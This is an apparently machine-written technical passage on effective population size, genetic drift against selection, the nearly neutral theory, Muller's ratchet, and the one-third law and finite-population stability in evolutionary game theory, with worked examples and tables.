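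The likeliest is that some flies left far more offspring than others. The effect is easiest to derive for haploid individuals. Let N parents leave N offspring in total, and let V be the variance in the number of offspring per parent. A parent with k offspring accounts for k(k − 1) of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of offspring. Adding this up over all parents, the probability that two random offspring have the same parent is V/(N − 1). In the idealised population this probability is 1/Ne, so

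Ne = (N − 1)/V.

For example, if one of ten parents leaves six offspring, four leave one each and five leave none, the variance V is 3 and Ne is 9/3 = 3. If every parent leaves exactly one offspring, V is zero and there is no drift. In a Moran population, the number of offspring an individual leaves over its lifetime has a variance of about 2, which also explains why Ne is half the headcount.

For diploids, Stratton gives Ne ≈ (4N − 2)/(V + 2). Drift continues even when V is zero, because chance still decides which of a parent's two gene copies each offspring inherits. But with equal families, Ne is about twice the headcount, so zoos can slow the loss of diversity in a captive population by equalizing family sizes. For salmon, Stratton cites a variance of 69 in egg number, which would reduce 1,000 spawning fish to an effective size of 56. For Buri's flies, unequal families would explain the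 whole shortfall in Ne if V was about 4.7, compared with 1.9 under random reproduction, but Stratton notes that nobody knows the precise cause.

*The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* (2024) compares several ways ten parents could produce 75 offspring. When the parents leave five or ten offspring each, the effective size is 10.1. When three parents leave 25 each and the rest leave none, it is 3.1. When one parent leaves 50 and another leaves 25, it is 1.8. The gap between effective size and headcount can be much larger in wild populations. University of Washington teaching notes put the effective size of the red drum, a large fish in the Gulf of Mexico, at a thousandth of its headcount.

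A headcount can also mislead because it describes only the present. When population size changes, each generation multiplies H by its own factor, 1 − 1/N for haploids. The losses roughly add up, so the average that matters is the average of 1/N, not of N. This makes Ne the harmonic mean of the population sizes:

1/Ne = (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/Nₜ)/t.

In an example from Brown University, a population has 100, 100, 20 and 100 individuals over four generations. The ordinary mean is 80, but the average of the reciprocals is 0.02, so Ne is 50. *The Basics*, a course text with simulations, describes a longer bottleneck, in which a population of 100 drops to 10 for ten of 100 generations. The ordinary mean is 91 and the harmonic mean is 52.6. The simulated loss of diversity follows the curve for 52.6 much more closely than the curve for 91.

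A population that grows back does not regain the variants it lost. Stratton describes the Laysan finch, about 11,000 of which live on Laysan, a small Hawaiian island. In 1967 the US Fish and Wildlife Service moved some to another atoll, and in 1973 two birds from there settled on North Island, where the population later fluctuated around 30 to 50. Two birds carry four copies of each gene, so founding a population from them removes a quarter of the diversity on average. The 11,000 birds on Laysan would lose only one part in 22,000 per generation if their effective size matched their number.

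In clonal organisms, Ne depends on how much copies of the same genotype tend to live or die together. A meadow might have 1,000 grass plants that spread by runners from ten seedlings, and so only ten genotypes. If each plant lives and dies independently, chance acts on 1,000 units and Ne is near 1,000. If diseases and droughts kill or spare all plants of a genotype together, chance acts on ten units and Ne is near ten. The same applies to AI models that run in many copies.

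Clonal reproduction also weakens selection because a clone passes on its whole genome as a single unit. Sexual parents shuffle their genes, so a good mutation can separate from a bad one nearby. *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate* (2026) explains that the lack of shuffling lowers the effective size (Ne) and makes selection less able to remove harmful mutations. Selection elsewhere in the genome can thus reduce Ne without changing the headcount. *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size* (2026) notes that selection also makes reproductive success more unequal.

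Definitions of Ne can disagree when the population size changes from one generation to the next. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) compares the inbreeding effective size, which is based on shared ancestry, with the variance effective size, which is based on how much frequencies fluctuate. If 1,000 learners each pick one of two teachers at random, half of all pairs of learners share a teacher, so the inbreeding effective size is 2. But the learners split almost evenly between the two teachers' methods, so the variance effective size is about 1,000. The variance effective size is the relevant measure for fixation probabilities, because in the diffusion formula they depend on the strength of selection relative to the variance of frequency changes.

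### When drift outweighs selection

The strength of drift determines how often a worse variant takes over. Consider a mutant that is 1 per cent less fit than the residents at every frequency, so r = 0.99. The Moran formula for constant fitness, ρ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N), applies to harmful mutants as well as beneficial ones:

| N | Fixation probability ρ | Neutral benchmark 1/N | ρ as a share of the benchmark |
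|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.1 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.0058 | 0.01 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.001 | 0.04% |

The disadvantage is the same in every row, but it makes almost no difference to the variant's chance of fixation in a population of ten and almost entirely prevents fixation in a population of 1,000.

To find where the change happens, write s for the size of the disadvantage, here 0.01. For small s, the Moran formula is approximately ρ = s/(e^(Ns) − 1). Dividing by the neutral benchmark gives

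ρ/(1/N) ≈ Ns/(e^(Ns) − 1).

The ratio now depends on population size and disadvantage only through their product, Ns. When Ns is small, e^(Ns) is about 1 + Ns + (Ns)²/2, and the ratio is about 1 − Ns/2, so the mutant is almost as likely to fix as a neutral one. When Ns is large, the ratio is about Ns × e^(−Ns), which falls exponentially.

A Moran population has an effective size of N/2, so Ns equals 2Ne s. Substituting 2Ne s for Ns gives a result that holds for haploid populations in general. A harmful mutant's chance of fixation relative to a neutral one's is 2Ne s/(e^(2Ne s) − 1). *Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution* uses an equivalent formula to argue that only very slightly harmful mutations can reach fixation in populations of reasonable size. For a beneficial mutant with an equal advantage, the ratio is 2Ne s/(1 − e^(−2Ne s)).

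| Ne × s | Harmful mutant, relative to neutral | Beneficial mutant, relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.00000004 | 20 |

Drift therefore dominates when Ne times the fitness difference, s, is well below one, and selection dominates when it is well above one. Comparing time scales gives the same rule. Selection needs on the order of 1/s generations to change a variant's frequency substantially, while drift needs on the order of Ne generations to fix or eliminate a variant that is already common. If Ne is much smaller than 1/s, drift usually settles the outcome before selection has much effect.

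Sources place the boundary at slightly different values. The University of British Columbia's *Evolution in Finite Populations* compares 4Ns with 1 for diploids, while *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* treats mutations as effectively neutral when Ne s is far below 1 and as governed by selection when it is far above 10. The difference doesn't matter for mutations at either extreme, but for those in between, computing the ratio is better than applying a threshold.

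In a game, the fitness difference changes as the mutant spreads, so a single s does not describe it. In the running game, the worse strategy's chance of fixation still falls quickly as the population grows. A lone B-player among A-players earns less than they do, and if its descendants take over, everyone's payoff falls from 6 to 2. In the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, the probability of this takeover is 0.222 in a population of four, 0.019 in a population of ten and 0.0006 in a population of 20. If the two strategies were equally good, the probabilities would be 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, so among four players the takeover is almost as likely as it would be without the disadvantage.

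### The nearly neutral theory

A small fixation probability can still matter if harmful mutants keep arising. If each individual in a haploid population of size N produces a new neutral mutation with probability μ per generation, the population receives Nμ such mutations per generation. Each has a probability of 1/N of fixing, so neutral mutations fix at a rate of Nμ × 1/N = μ per generation, regardless of population size. For harmful mutations arising at the same rate, the fixation rate is μ times the ratio in the table above, so it does depend on population size.

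Harmful mutations are much more common than beneficial ones. Suppose there are 100 mutations that lower fitness by 1 per cent for every one that raises it by 1 per cent. In a Moran population of 100, harmful mutations reach fixation 37 times as often as beneficial ones, and fitness declines. But in a population of 1,000 with the same ratio of harmful to beneficial mutations, beneficial ones reach fixation more than 200 times as often as harmful ones, and fitness rises.

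The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968 that most genetic changes that become fixed are neutral. According to *Molecular Population Genetics* (2017), he was responding to two observations: populations contained more genetic variation than selection seemed able to maintain, and genetic differences between species grew in proportion to the time since they separated. Neutral evolution at the constant rate μ directly explains the second.

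Kimura's colleague Tomoko Ohta extended the theory in the 1970s. She argued that many mutations have a small effect, with s close to 1/Ne, rather than being strictly neutral or clearly harmful. The same mutation can then be effectively neutral in a small population and subject to selection in a large one. Her nearly neutral theory therefore predicts that species with a smaller effective size should accumulate more slightly harmful changes, a testable prediction that strict neutrality does not make.

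*Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* tests the prediction on bacteria that live inside insect cells. These bacteria have small effective populations, partly because each host passes only a few of them to its offspring. Across their whole genomes, they have an excess of radical amino-acid changes, which replace one building block of a protein with a chemically very different one and are therefore more likely to do damage. Life inside a host could also make some genes unnecessary, so that changes in them do no harm, but this would better explain an excess in particular genes than one across the genome.

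In birds, DNA repair favours two of the four DNA letters, G and C, which helps some mutations spread whether or not they are useful. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* (2019) found that this bias hides the expected relation with effective population size.

### Muller's ratchet

In populations that reproduce without sex, the accumulation of harmful mutations can become irreversible. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* explains the mechanism. The individuals with the fewest harmful mutations are the fittest, but there may be only a few of them, and by chance they may all die or leave only offspring with further mutations. If mutations almost never reverse, the population cannot regain this group. The group with the next fewest mutations becomes the fittest, and the process can repeat. Biologists call each such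 loss a click of the ratchet. Sexual reproduction can undo a click, because two parents with different harmful mutations can have a child that inherits neither.

Population size affects how easily chance can eliminate the fittest individuals. Suppose each individual acquires an average of U new harmful mutations per generation, and each mutation lowers fitness by a fraction s. When mutation and selection balance, the number of harmful mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution with mean U/s, so about N × e^(−U/s) individuals in a population of N have none. With U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, this fittest group makes up e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent, of the population. A population of 100,000 has about 670 such individuals and is unlikely to lose them all soon, but a population of 1,000 has about seven and could lose them much sooner.

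Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own small genome, which normally passes from mothers to offspring without being shuffled. This gives it a smaller effective population than the rest of the genome. *Muller's ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution* (Howe and Denver, 2008) reports that, among wild strains of this roundworm, many lineages have frequent protein-altering changes and deletions that disrupt gene function. Strains with a higher proportion of genomes carrying deletions had fewer offspring. This correlation links the accumulated damage to reproduction, which counting mutations alone cannot do, although other genetic differences between strains may contribute to it. Howe and Denver also found mutations that appear to compensate by reducing the share of damaged genomes, which suggests that the decline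 is not inevitable.

Comparing sexual and asexual plants gives more direct evidence about the effect of asexual reproduction. In *Mutation Accumulation in an Asexual Relative of Arabidopsis*, Lovell, Williamson and colleagues (2017) studied eight pairs of *Boechera* plants, each with one sexual and one asexual genotype from the same area. The asexual plants carried more new mutations, and the pairing makes environmental differences a less likely explanation.

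Sexual populations can also accumulate slightly harmful mutations, a process some biologists call Ohta's ratchet, but occasional beneficial mutations may offset the damage. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* simulates populations of 20,000 people in which each person acquires two new harmful mutations on average. Many slightly harmful mutations reach fixation in the simulations, but far fewer beneficial ones with larger effects are enough to balance them. Determining whether a population is declining therefore requires weighing the effects of harmful fixations against those of beneficial ones, rather than only counting the harmful ones.

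### The drift barrier

Drift may also limit how far selection can improve a trait. As a trait approaches perfection, each further improvement brings a smaller benefit. Once the benefit is well below 1/Ne, selection can no longer reliably favour the improvement. The biologist Michael Lynch has applied this drift-barrier argument to the mutation rate.

Most mutations with any effect are harmful, so selection should favour accurate copying of DNA over mutator alleles, which are variants that make copying less accurate. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* (2024) explains that in a sexual species a mutator allele's disadvantage is roughly the harm done by the extra mutations it causes in one generation, because reshuffling soon separates it from the mutations it caused earlier. If it causes 0.01 extra harmful mutations per generation and each lowers fitness by 1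 per cent, the disadvantage is 0.0001. Selection can remove such an allele from a population with an effective size of a million, but not reliably from one of 1,000. Species with a larger effective size should therefore have lower mutation rates.

Across very different forms of life, mutation rates are lower in species with larger effective population sizes, according to *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022), which reports that rates vary by three orders of magnitude between species. In its laboratory experiments, microbes that lacked an important repair system still evolved lower mutation rates, so at least these strains had not reached a physical limit on accuracy. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026) expresses more doubt that effective size explains the differences among mammals, whose effective sizes vary much less.

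A stronger challenge comes from how far observed mutation rates are above the drift barrier. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (2021) estimates the barrier for several species and compares it with their observed rates. Baker's yeast has about 0.0017 mutations per functional genome per generation, more than 3,000 times its estimated barrier. The observed rate is about 2,000 times the barrier in the bacterium *E. coli* and over 100 times in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about fitness effects and effective population sizes, but the errors would have to be very large to explain such gaps. The relation across species is good evidence that effective size influences mutation rates, but much weaker evidence that drift stops them from falling further.

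### How much of evolution is neutral?

Drift and selection can produce the same outcome, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* describes a debate that began in the 1950s over the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*, whose shells are mostly pink in some places and mostly yellow or brown in others. Local conditions may favour different colours, or chance may have fixed them. Biologists still disagree about the snails, and there is a similar but larger dispute about DNA.

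*Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* (2009) divides the neutral theory into separate claims: that nearly all new mutations are either neutral or strongly harmful, that most fixed differences between species are neutral, and that selection on one part of the genome has little effect on neutral variants nearby.

The last claim has held up least well, because diversity at a neutral site depends on selection at nearby sites as well as on the number of individuals. When a beneficial mutation spreads rapidly, neutral variants close to it on the same chromosome spread with it, which biologists call genetic draft. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes the variants around it. *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size* treats both effects as established causes of lower effective size.

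Some supporters of selection go further and argue that most mutations reach fixation because of draft. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022) gives the neutralist reply that a mutation that spreads with a beneficial neighbour may still have almost no effect of its own. Frequent draft would also lower Ne, allowing more slightly harmful mutations to reach fixation. The reply is sound, but it defends only the claim that most fixed mutations have little effect on fitness, not Kimura's broader claim that drift alone determined which of them spread.

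The main disagreement now is over how many of the mutations that become fixed are strictly neutral, nearly neutral or strongly beneficial. *Near Neutral Selectionist Theories (NNST) for SARS-CoV-2* (2026) notes that all sides expect selection to eliminate strongly harmful mutations, which the paper considers the majority of new ones. The proportions probably differ between species, because the same mutation can be effectively neutral at an effective population size of 10,000 and clearly harmful at ten million. The question is harder still for visible traits, and *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes the contribution of neutral evolution to them as poorly understood. Evidence that most changes in DNA are neutral would not settle that question, because most of those changes may have no visible effect.

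## Testing whether selection favours a strategy: the one-third law and stability in finite populations

A mutant with a constant advantage passes any reasonable test of whether selection favours it. It is fitter than the residents from the start, its fixation probability is above 1/N, and it is more likely to take over a population of residents than a single resident is to take over a population of mutants. In a game, a strategy can pass one of these tests and fail another, because its payoff depends on how common it is.

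### Three tests that can disagree

The simplest test compares payoffs at the moment the mutant appears. A lone A-player meets only B-players and earns b. Each B-player meets the A-player once and other B-players N − 2 times. The mutant therefore earns more than the residents if

b(N − 1) > c + d(N − 2).

In this case, Taylor and colleagues say that selection favours A invading B. They say that selection favours A replacing B only if ρ_A, the fixation probability of a lone A-player among B-players, is above 1/N. Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B, the fixation probability of a lone B-player among A-players, shows which takeover is more likely and, when mutations are rare, which strategy the population spends more time playing.

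In the running example with five players, a lone A-player earns 1 and each B-player earns 2.25, so selection opposes invasion by A. Under pairwise comparison with β = 0.1, the fixation probabilities are ρ_A = 0.189 and ρ_B = 0.171. Both are below the neutral value of 0.2, so selection opposes replacement in either direction, but A is more likely to replace B than B is to replace A.

The tests for invasion and replacement can also give different results. With payoffs 3.1, 1.02, 3 and 1 and fitness equal to payoff, Taylor and colleagues find that in populations of 51 to 100 a lone A-player earns less than the residents but has a fixation probability above 1/N. With payoffs 1.9, 1.1, 2 and 1, it earns more than the residents in populations of 12 to 29, but its fixation probability is below 1/N. They show that eight combinations of invasion and replacement results are possible for two strategies.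 *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) still derives separate conditions for ρ_A > 1/N, ρ_B > 1/N and ρ_A > ρ_B.

### Deriving the weak-selection condition

The exact formula for ρ_A gives no simple rule in terms of the four payoffs, but Nowak and colleagues found one by assuming that selection is weak.

Let Δ(j) be A's payoff minus B's when there are j A-players. In the Moran process with small w, the ratio γ(j) is approximately 1 − wΔ(j). Multiplying the first k ratios and dropping terms in w² and higher gives

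γ(1)γ(2)…γ(k) ≈ 1 − w[Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(k)].

The denominator of the fixation formula is 1 plus these products for every k from 1 to N − 1. Δ(1) appears in all N − 1 of them, Δ(2) in N − 2, and Δ(j) in N − j. Therefore

ρ_A ≈ 1 / [N − w Σ (N − j)Δ(j)],

where the sum runs over j from 1 to N − 1. The fixation probability is above 1/N if this weighted sum of payoff differences is positive. For the running game with N = 5, the sum is easy to work out by hand:

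| A-players | A's payoff minus B's | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | 4 | −5 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 3 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 |

The products add up to −2.5, so ρ_A ≈ 1/(5 + 2.5w). This is below 1/5 because A's large advantage when it is common has little weight in the sum.

To get the general condition, write the payoff difference as

Δ(j) = [(a − b − c + d)j + (b − d)N − a + d]/(N − 1).

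The weights N − j add up to N(N − 1)/2, and the products j(N − j) add up to N(N − 1)(N + 1)/6. Substituting these sums and collecting the terms for each payoff gives

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

For the running game, this condition becomes 8N − 13 > 7N − 5, or N > 8. Selection opposes A at N = 5, has no first-order effect at N = 8, and favours A from N = 9 onwards. At N = 20 the weighted sum is +40, so ρ_A ≈ 1/(20 − 40w), which is above 1/20.

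When N is large, dividing by N leaves a + 2b > c + 2d. In a coordination game, this is the same as

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d) < 1/3.

According to the one-third law, weak selection in a large population favours A replacing B if the invasion barrier is below one third. The running game has a barrier of one quarter, so it meets this condition.

The inequality a + 2b > c + 2d means A earns more than B when A-players make up a third of the population. In a coexistence game, A earns more than B when A's frequency is below x*, so the inequality requires x* to be above one third. Traulsen and Hauert put this threshold at two thirds, which does not follow from their own inequality.

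### Why one third?

The weights N − j reflect how often an invasion attempt visits each mix of strategies. Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, calculated this for a neutral mutant that starts as one individual and ends in either extinction or fixation. On average, the Moran process spends N/j steps with j mutants. Most steps at low j change nothing, because a resident replaces another resident. If we count only the steps that change the number of mutants, the expected number at j is

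2(N − j)/N.

In a neutral Moran process that starts with one mutant, the expected number of times the population changes from a given number of mutants is almost 2 for one mutant, 1 when mutants are half of the population, and close to 0 near fixation. Weak selection hardly changes these numbers. The average mutant share of the population, weighted by these numbers, is (N + 1)/(3N), which is close to one third in a large population. Payoffs at low mutant frequencies matter more because more of the changes happen at those frequencies.

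The coefficients in the exact condition are proportional to the number of encounters of each kind over an average invasion attempt. At N = 5 they are 3, 9, 6 and 6, so an A-player meets another A-player in 3 of every 12 encounters and a B-player in the other 9, while a B-player meets each type equally often. In the running game, A therefore earns 2.25 on average and B earns 2.5. At N = 20, A averages 2.58 and B 2.37. Ohtsuki and colleagues prove that, under weak selection, ρ_A is above 1/N exactly when A's average payoff over an invasion attempt is higher than B's.

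This average includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. If we counted only attempts in which the mutants take over, the weight at j would be proportional to j(N − j), which is the same for j and N − j, and the average share would be one half. The average share is one third because most attempts fail while the mutants are still rare.

The same result follows from tracing ancestry backwards. Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2012), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, prove the law in this way for the diffusion approximation. When selection is weak and A starts from a small share, they show, the change in its fixation probability is proportional to

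(b − d) + (a − b − c + d)/3,

which is A's payoff minus B's at a share of one third. For the running game, this is −1 + 4/3 = 1/3.

The law also holds under many update rules, including the Moran process, the Wright–Fisher process and pairwise comparison. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, credit Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret with a more general proof, which covers every process whose family trees follow Kingman's coalescent, the standard model of ancestry, in which lineages merge two at a time. It does not cover populations in which one parent can produce a large share of the next generation.

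Estimating a fixation probability directly means repeating an invasion experiment about as many times as there are individuals in the population. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggest instead mixing the two types in a large population, with A at one third, and measuring which grows faster. This is much less work, but it relies on the assumptions behind the one-third law.

### Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B

The ratio ρ_B/ρ_A is the product of all N − 1 ratios γ(j). Under weak selection,

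ρ_B/ρ_A ≈ 1 − w[Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(N − 1)].

Every payoff difference now has the same weight, so the average share of A-players is one half instead of about one third. Takeover by A is more likely than takeover by B if

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

In a large population this becomes a + b > c + d. In a coordination game, x* is then below one half, so A is risk-dominant, meaning it has the larger basin of attraction. For the running game, the condition is N > 4. In populations of five to eight, A therefore has a higher fixation probability than B, but selection does not favour it over a neutral mutant.

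Traulsen and Hauert combine the two conditions for coordination games in large populations under weak selection:

| Invasion barrier x* | A replacing B | B replacing A | More likely takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Favoured | Opposed | By A |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Opposed | Opposed | By A |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Opposed | Opposed | By B |
| Above 2/3 | Opposed | Favoured | By B |

Risk dominance is thus a weaker requirement than the one-third law. It is also less sensitive to the strength of selection under pairwise comparison, where the condition for ρ_A > ρ_B holds at any β. In the running game the ratio is exactly

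ρ_B/ρ_A = e^(−β(N − 4)).

With β = 0.01, B's fixation probability is 85 per cent of A's at N = 20 and 38 per cent at N = 100. The Moran process with fitness equal to payoff does not follow this rule. With four players, A's fixation probability was 0.137 and B's was 0.222, although the two should be equal under the weak-selection condition.

### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Nowak and colleagues apply the condition to a long-standing puzzle about cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation with other tit-for-tat players, but a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses the first round of every match and never makes up the loss, so it is unclear how the strategy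 could spread from a single individual.

If a match lasts n rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players earn 3n each and two defectors earn n each. When the strategies meet, tit-for-tat earns n − 1 and the defector earns n + 4. Substituting these payoffs into the weak-selection condition gives

n > (6N + 3)/(2N − 4).

| Population size | Average number of rounds must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 |
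| 4 | 6.75 |
| Very large | 3 |

In a population of two, selection never favours tit-for-tat, however many rounds are played, because the only match is between tit-for-tat and a defector, who always earns more. In a large population, the invasion barrier for a game of n rounds is 1/(2n − 3), which equals one third at three rounds and 1/17 at ten.

Selection can therefore favour tit-for-tat replacing defectors even when it starts from a single player and cooperators do not cluster or arrive in groups. Cooperation may not last, however, because unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players when no defectors are present. They can therefore spread by drift, and defectors can then exploit them.

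At a fixed selection intensity, Nowak and colleagues find that Nρ, the fixation probability relative to the neutral benchmark, first rises and then falls as the population grows. The condition describes the limit of very weak selection, so it does not imply that larger populations are always better for tit-for-tat. In a very small population, each defector that exploits a tit-for-tat player also makes up a large share of that player's competition. In a very large one, tit-for-tat has to grow from one player to x*N players against selection, and drift rarely carries it that far.

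The running game follows the same pattern. Under pairwise comparison with β = 0.01, the exact formula gives:

| N | ρ_A | ρ_A relative to 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 1.11 |
| 250 | 0.0047 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.00076 | 0.76 |

Stronger selection narrows the range of population sizes in which A is favoured. With payoffs 2.9, 1.8, 2.2 and 2 and fitness equal to payoff, Taylor and colleagues find that ρ_A is above 1/N only in populations of 10 to 76. The barrier in that game is 2/9, which is below 1/3, so from the one-third law alone we would expect selection to favour A in every large population.

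### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that rare mutants cannot invade in an infinite population. B is an ESS against A if d > b, or if d = b and c > a. In a coordination game, both strategies qualify.

This definition concerns only what happens while mutants are very rare. In a finite population, drift can carry them past that stage. Nowak and colleagues therefore propose a stricter concept, ESS_N, with two conditions for a population of size N. B is an ESS_N if a lone A-player earns less than the B-players, and if ρ_A is below 1/N. Under weak selection the conditions are

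b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2)

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

In a large population, the two conditions reduce to d > b and x* > 1/3. An ordinary ESS meets the condition d > b, but selection may still favour its replacement. In the running example, B is an ESS_N only in populations of seven or fewer, and A is an ESS_N in populations of four or more, so both are ESS_N in populations of four to seven.

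Nowak and colleagues give an example with payoffs a = 20, b = 0, c = 17 and d = 1. Both strategies are ordinary ESSs, but only B is an ESS_N in populations of 2 to 12. Both are ESS_N in populations of 13 to 52, and only A is in populations of 53 or more. The running game has the same invasion barrier x* of one quarter, but selection favours A there in populations of more than eight, compared with more than 53 here. Two games with the same x* can therefore give opposite results in a population of 30, so the full condition is safer than the one-third law at such sizes.

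In their other example, B dominates A, so A is not an ordinary ESS. Yet only A is an ESS_N in populations of up to 17. Both strategies are ESS_N in populations of 18 to 21, and only B is in populations of 22 or more. Payoffs of 1, 28, 2 and 30 fit these thresholds. In a population of two, an A-player who meets a B-player earns 28, while the B-player earns 2. The A-player would gain 2 by switching to B, but would raise its only competitor's payoff by 28. Biologists use the term spite for behaviour that harms both the actor and others, and Taylor and colleagues show that its advantage is greatest in the smallest populations.

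*On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* identifies games that have an ESS in an infinite population but may have no ESS_N in finite populations, however large, depending on the selection process. With more than two strategies, an ESS_N must pass both tests against every alternative.

The protection can be very slight. In the running game with five players and β = 0.01, B is an ESS_N, but a lone A-player takes over with probability 0.199, compared with 0.2 for a neutral mutant.

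### Where the law fails

The one-third law requires selection to be weak relative to population size. Traulsen and Hauert require Nw to be much smaller than 1, so a population of 10,000 needs a w well below 0.0001. The order of the two limits, weak selection and large population size, therefore matters. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, compare both orders and find that the choice affects the condition for ρ_A > 1/N but not the condition for ρ_A > ρ_B. This is a good reason to trust the comparison between two strategies more than the comparison with a neutral mutant when w is uncertain.

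Games with more than two players have no single threshold. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, review the general condition, which for three players is

3a₀ + 2a₁ + a₂ > 3b₀ + 2b₁ + b₂.

Here a₁, for example, is what an A-player earns when one of its two co-players also plays A, and b₁ is what a B-player earns with the same co-players. The weights are still largest for encounters in which A is rare, but the position of the invasion barrier no longer determines whether selection favours A. Suppose that A's payoff minus B's is −12, 5 and 12 when zero, one and two co-players play A. The strategies then earn equal payoffs at 40 per cent A-players, and selection opposes A. With differences of −4, −5 and 24, they also earn equal payoffs at 40 per cent, but selection favours A. For ρ_A > ρ_B, Gokhale and Traulsen give a simpler condition, in which all the payoffs have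 equal weight.

Games with more than two strategies also need a different formula. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) derives one for a three-type coordination game, and the formula agrees closely with a million simulated runs when selection is weak.

The one-third law can also fail when a population grows. Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants*, simulated coordination games in populations that started with 100 individuals and grew in proportion to the square root of time. Under the law, stronger selection should not help a mutant whose barrier is at or above one third, but in these populations it sometimes did. While the population is small, drift can carry the mutants to either side of the barrier. Growth then weakens drift, so mutants that have passed the barrier are less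 likely to fall back. Growth helps the mutants most at intermediate rates, because very fast growth weakens drift before they can reach the barrier. The law may also fail in populations of fluctuating size, according to *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*.

The law also depends on how payoffs affect reproduction or imitation. Wu and colleagues show that it holds for any smooth rule in which a small payoff difference has a proportional effect on the chance of imitation. It can fail if that proportional effect is zero. In one of their examples, the chance of imitation depends on the cube of the payoff difference, so individuals almost ignore small differences and respond strongly to large ones. Applying the same weights N − j to the cubed differences moves the threshold in a large population from one third to about 0.377. A's large advantage at high frequencies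 counts for more under this rule, so A can succeed despite a slightly higher barrier.

Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, examine rules under which a higher payoff lowers reproductive success. Both the one-third law and the risk-dominance condition then reverse. This would happen, for example, if a modeller entered a disadvantage such as waiting time as a positive payoff. The reversal would be a serious problem for that model, but it gives little reason to doubt the law itself.

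### A favoured mutant can still be unlikely to succeed

A fixation probability above 1/N can still be tiny when N is large. In the running game with β = 0.01, selection favours A at N = 250, but more than 99.5 per cent of lone A-players die out. At N = 5 selection opposes A, yet its fixation probability is 42 times as high as at N = 250. Someone who introduces a single mutant and wants to know how likely it is to take over needs the value of ρ, not just whether it exceeds 1/N.

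The benchmark 1/N is more informative when mutants keep appearing. Neutral mutants that arise at a fixed rate per individual reach fixation equally often in populations of any size, as neutral mutations in genes do. The ratio ρ_A/(1/N) therefore measures how much selection raises or lowers the rate of replacement. At N = 250, A replaces B about 18 per cent more often than a neutral mutant would, and at N = 5 it does so half a per cent less often.

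A fixation probability above 1/N can also be substantial. Nowak and colleagues consider the most favourable case for a mutant in a coordination game, where a is extremely large and c is zero. If fitness equals payoff, the fixation probability then approaches b/(b + d), however large the population is. For b = 1 and d = 2 this is one third, the same as for a mutant with a constant 50 per cent advantage, although the lone mutant initially earns only half as much as most residents.

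## Setting the strength of selection

In the running game with a population of 20, selection can favor or oppose the fixation of A, depending on its intensity β. Under pairwise comparison, a lone A-player takes over with probability 0.053 at β = 0.1 and 0.0076 at β = 1, compared with 0.05 for a neutral mutant. In an infinite population, the choice of β would not affect the outcome.

The replicator equation depends only on the difference between each type's fitness and the average. With fitness 1 − w + wπ, the constant 1 − w cancels, leaving w times the difference in π. A population with w = 0.1 therefore follows the same path as one with w = 1, but ten times more slowly. In a finite population, a smaller w weakens selection but not drift. Waiting ten times longer does not make up for this, because drift also accumulates over the extra time.

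Pairwise comparison is slightly different. As *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out, its large-population limit is not the standard replicator equation. For two strategies it is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_A − π_B)/2).

Here the effect of β on speed depends on the population's mix. But the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always has the same sign as the payoff difference, so β doesn't affect the direction of change or the invasion barrier.

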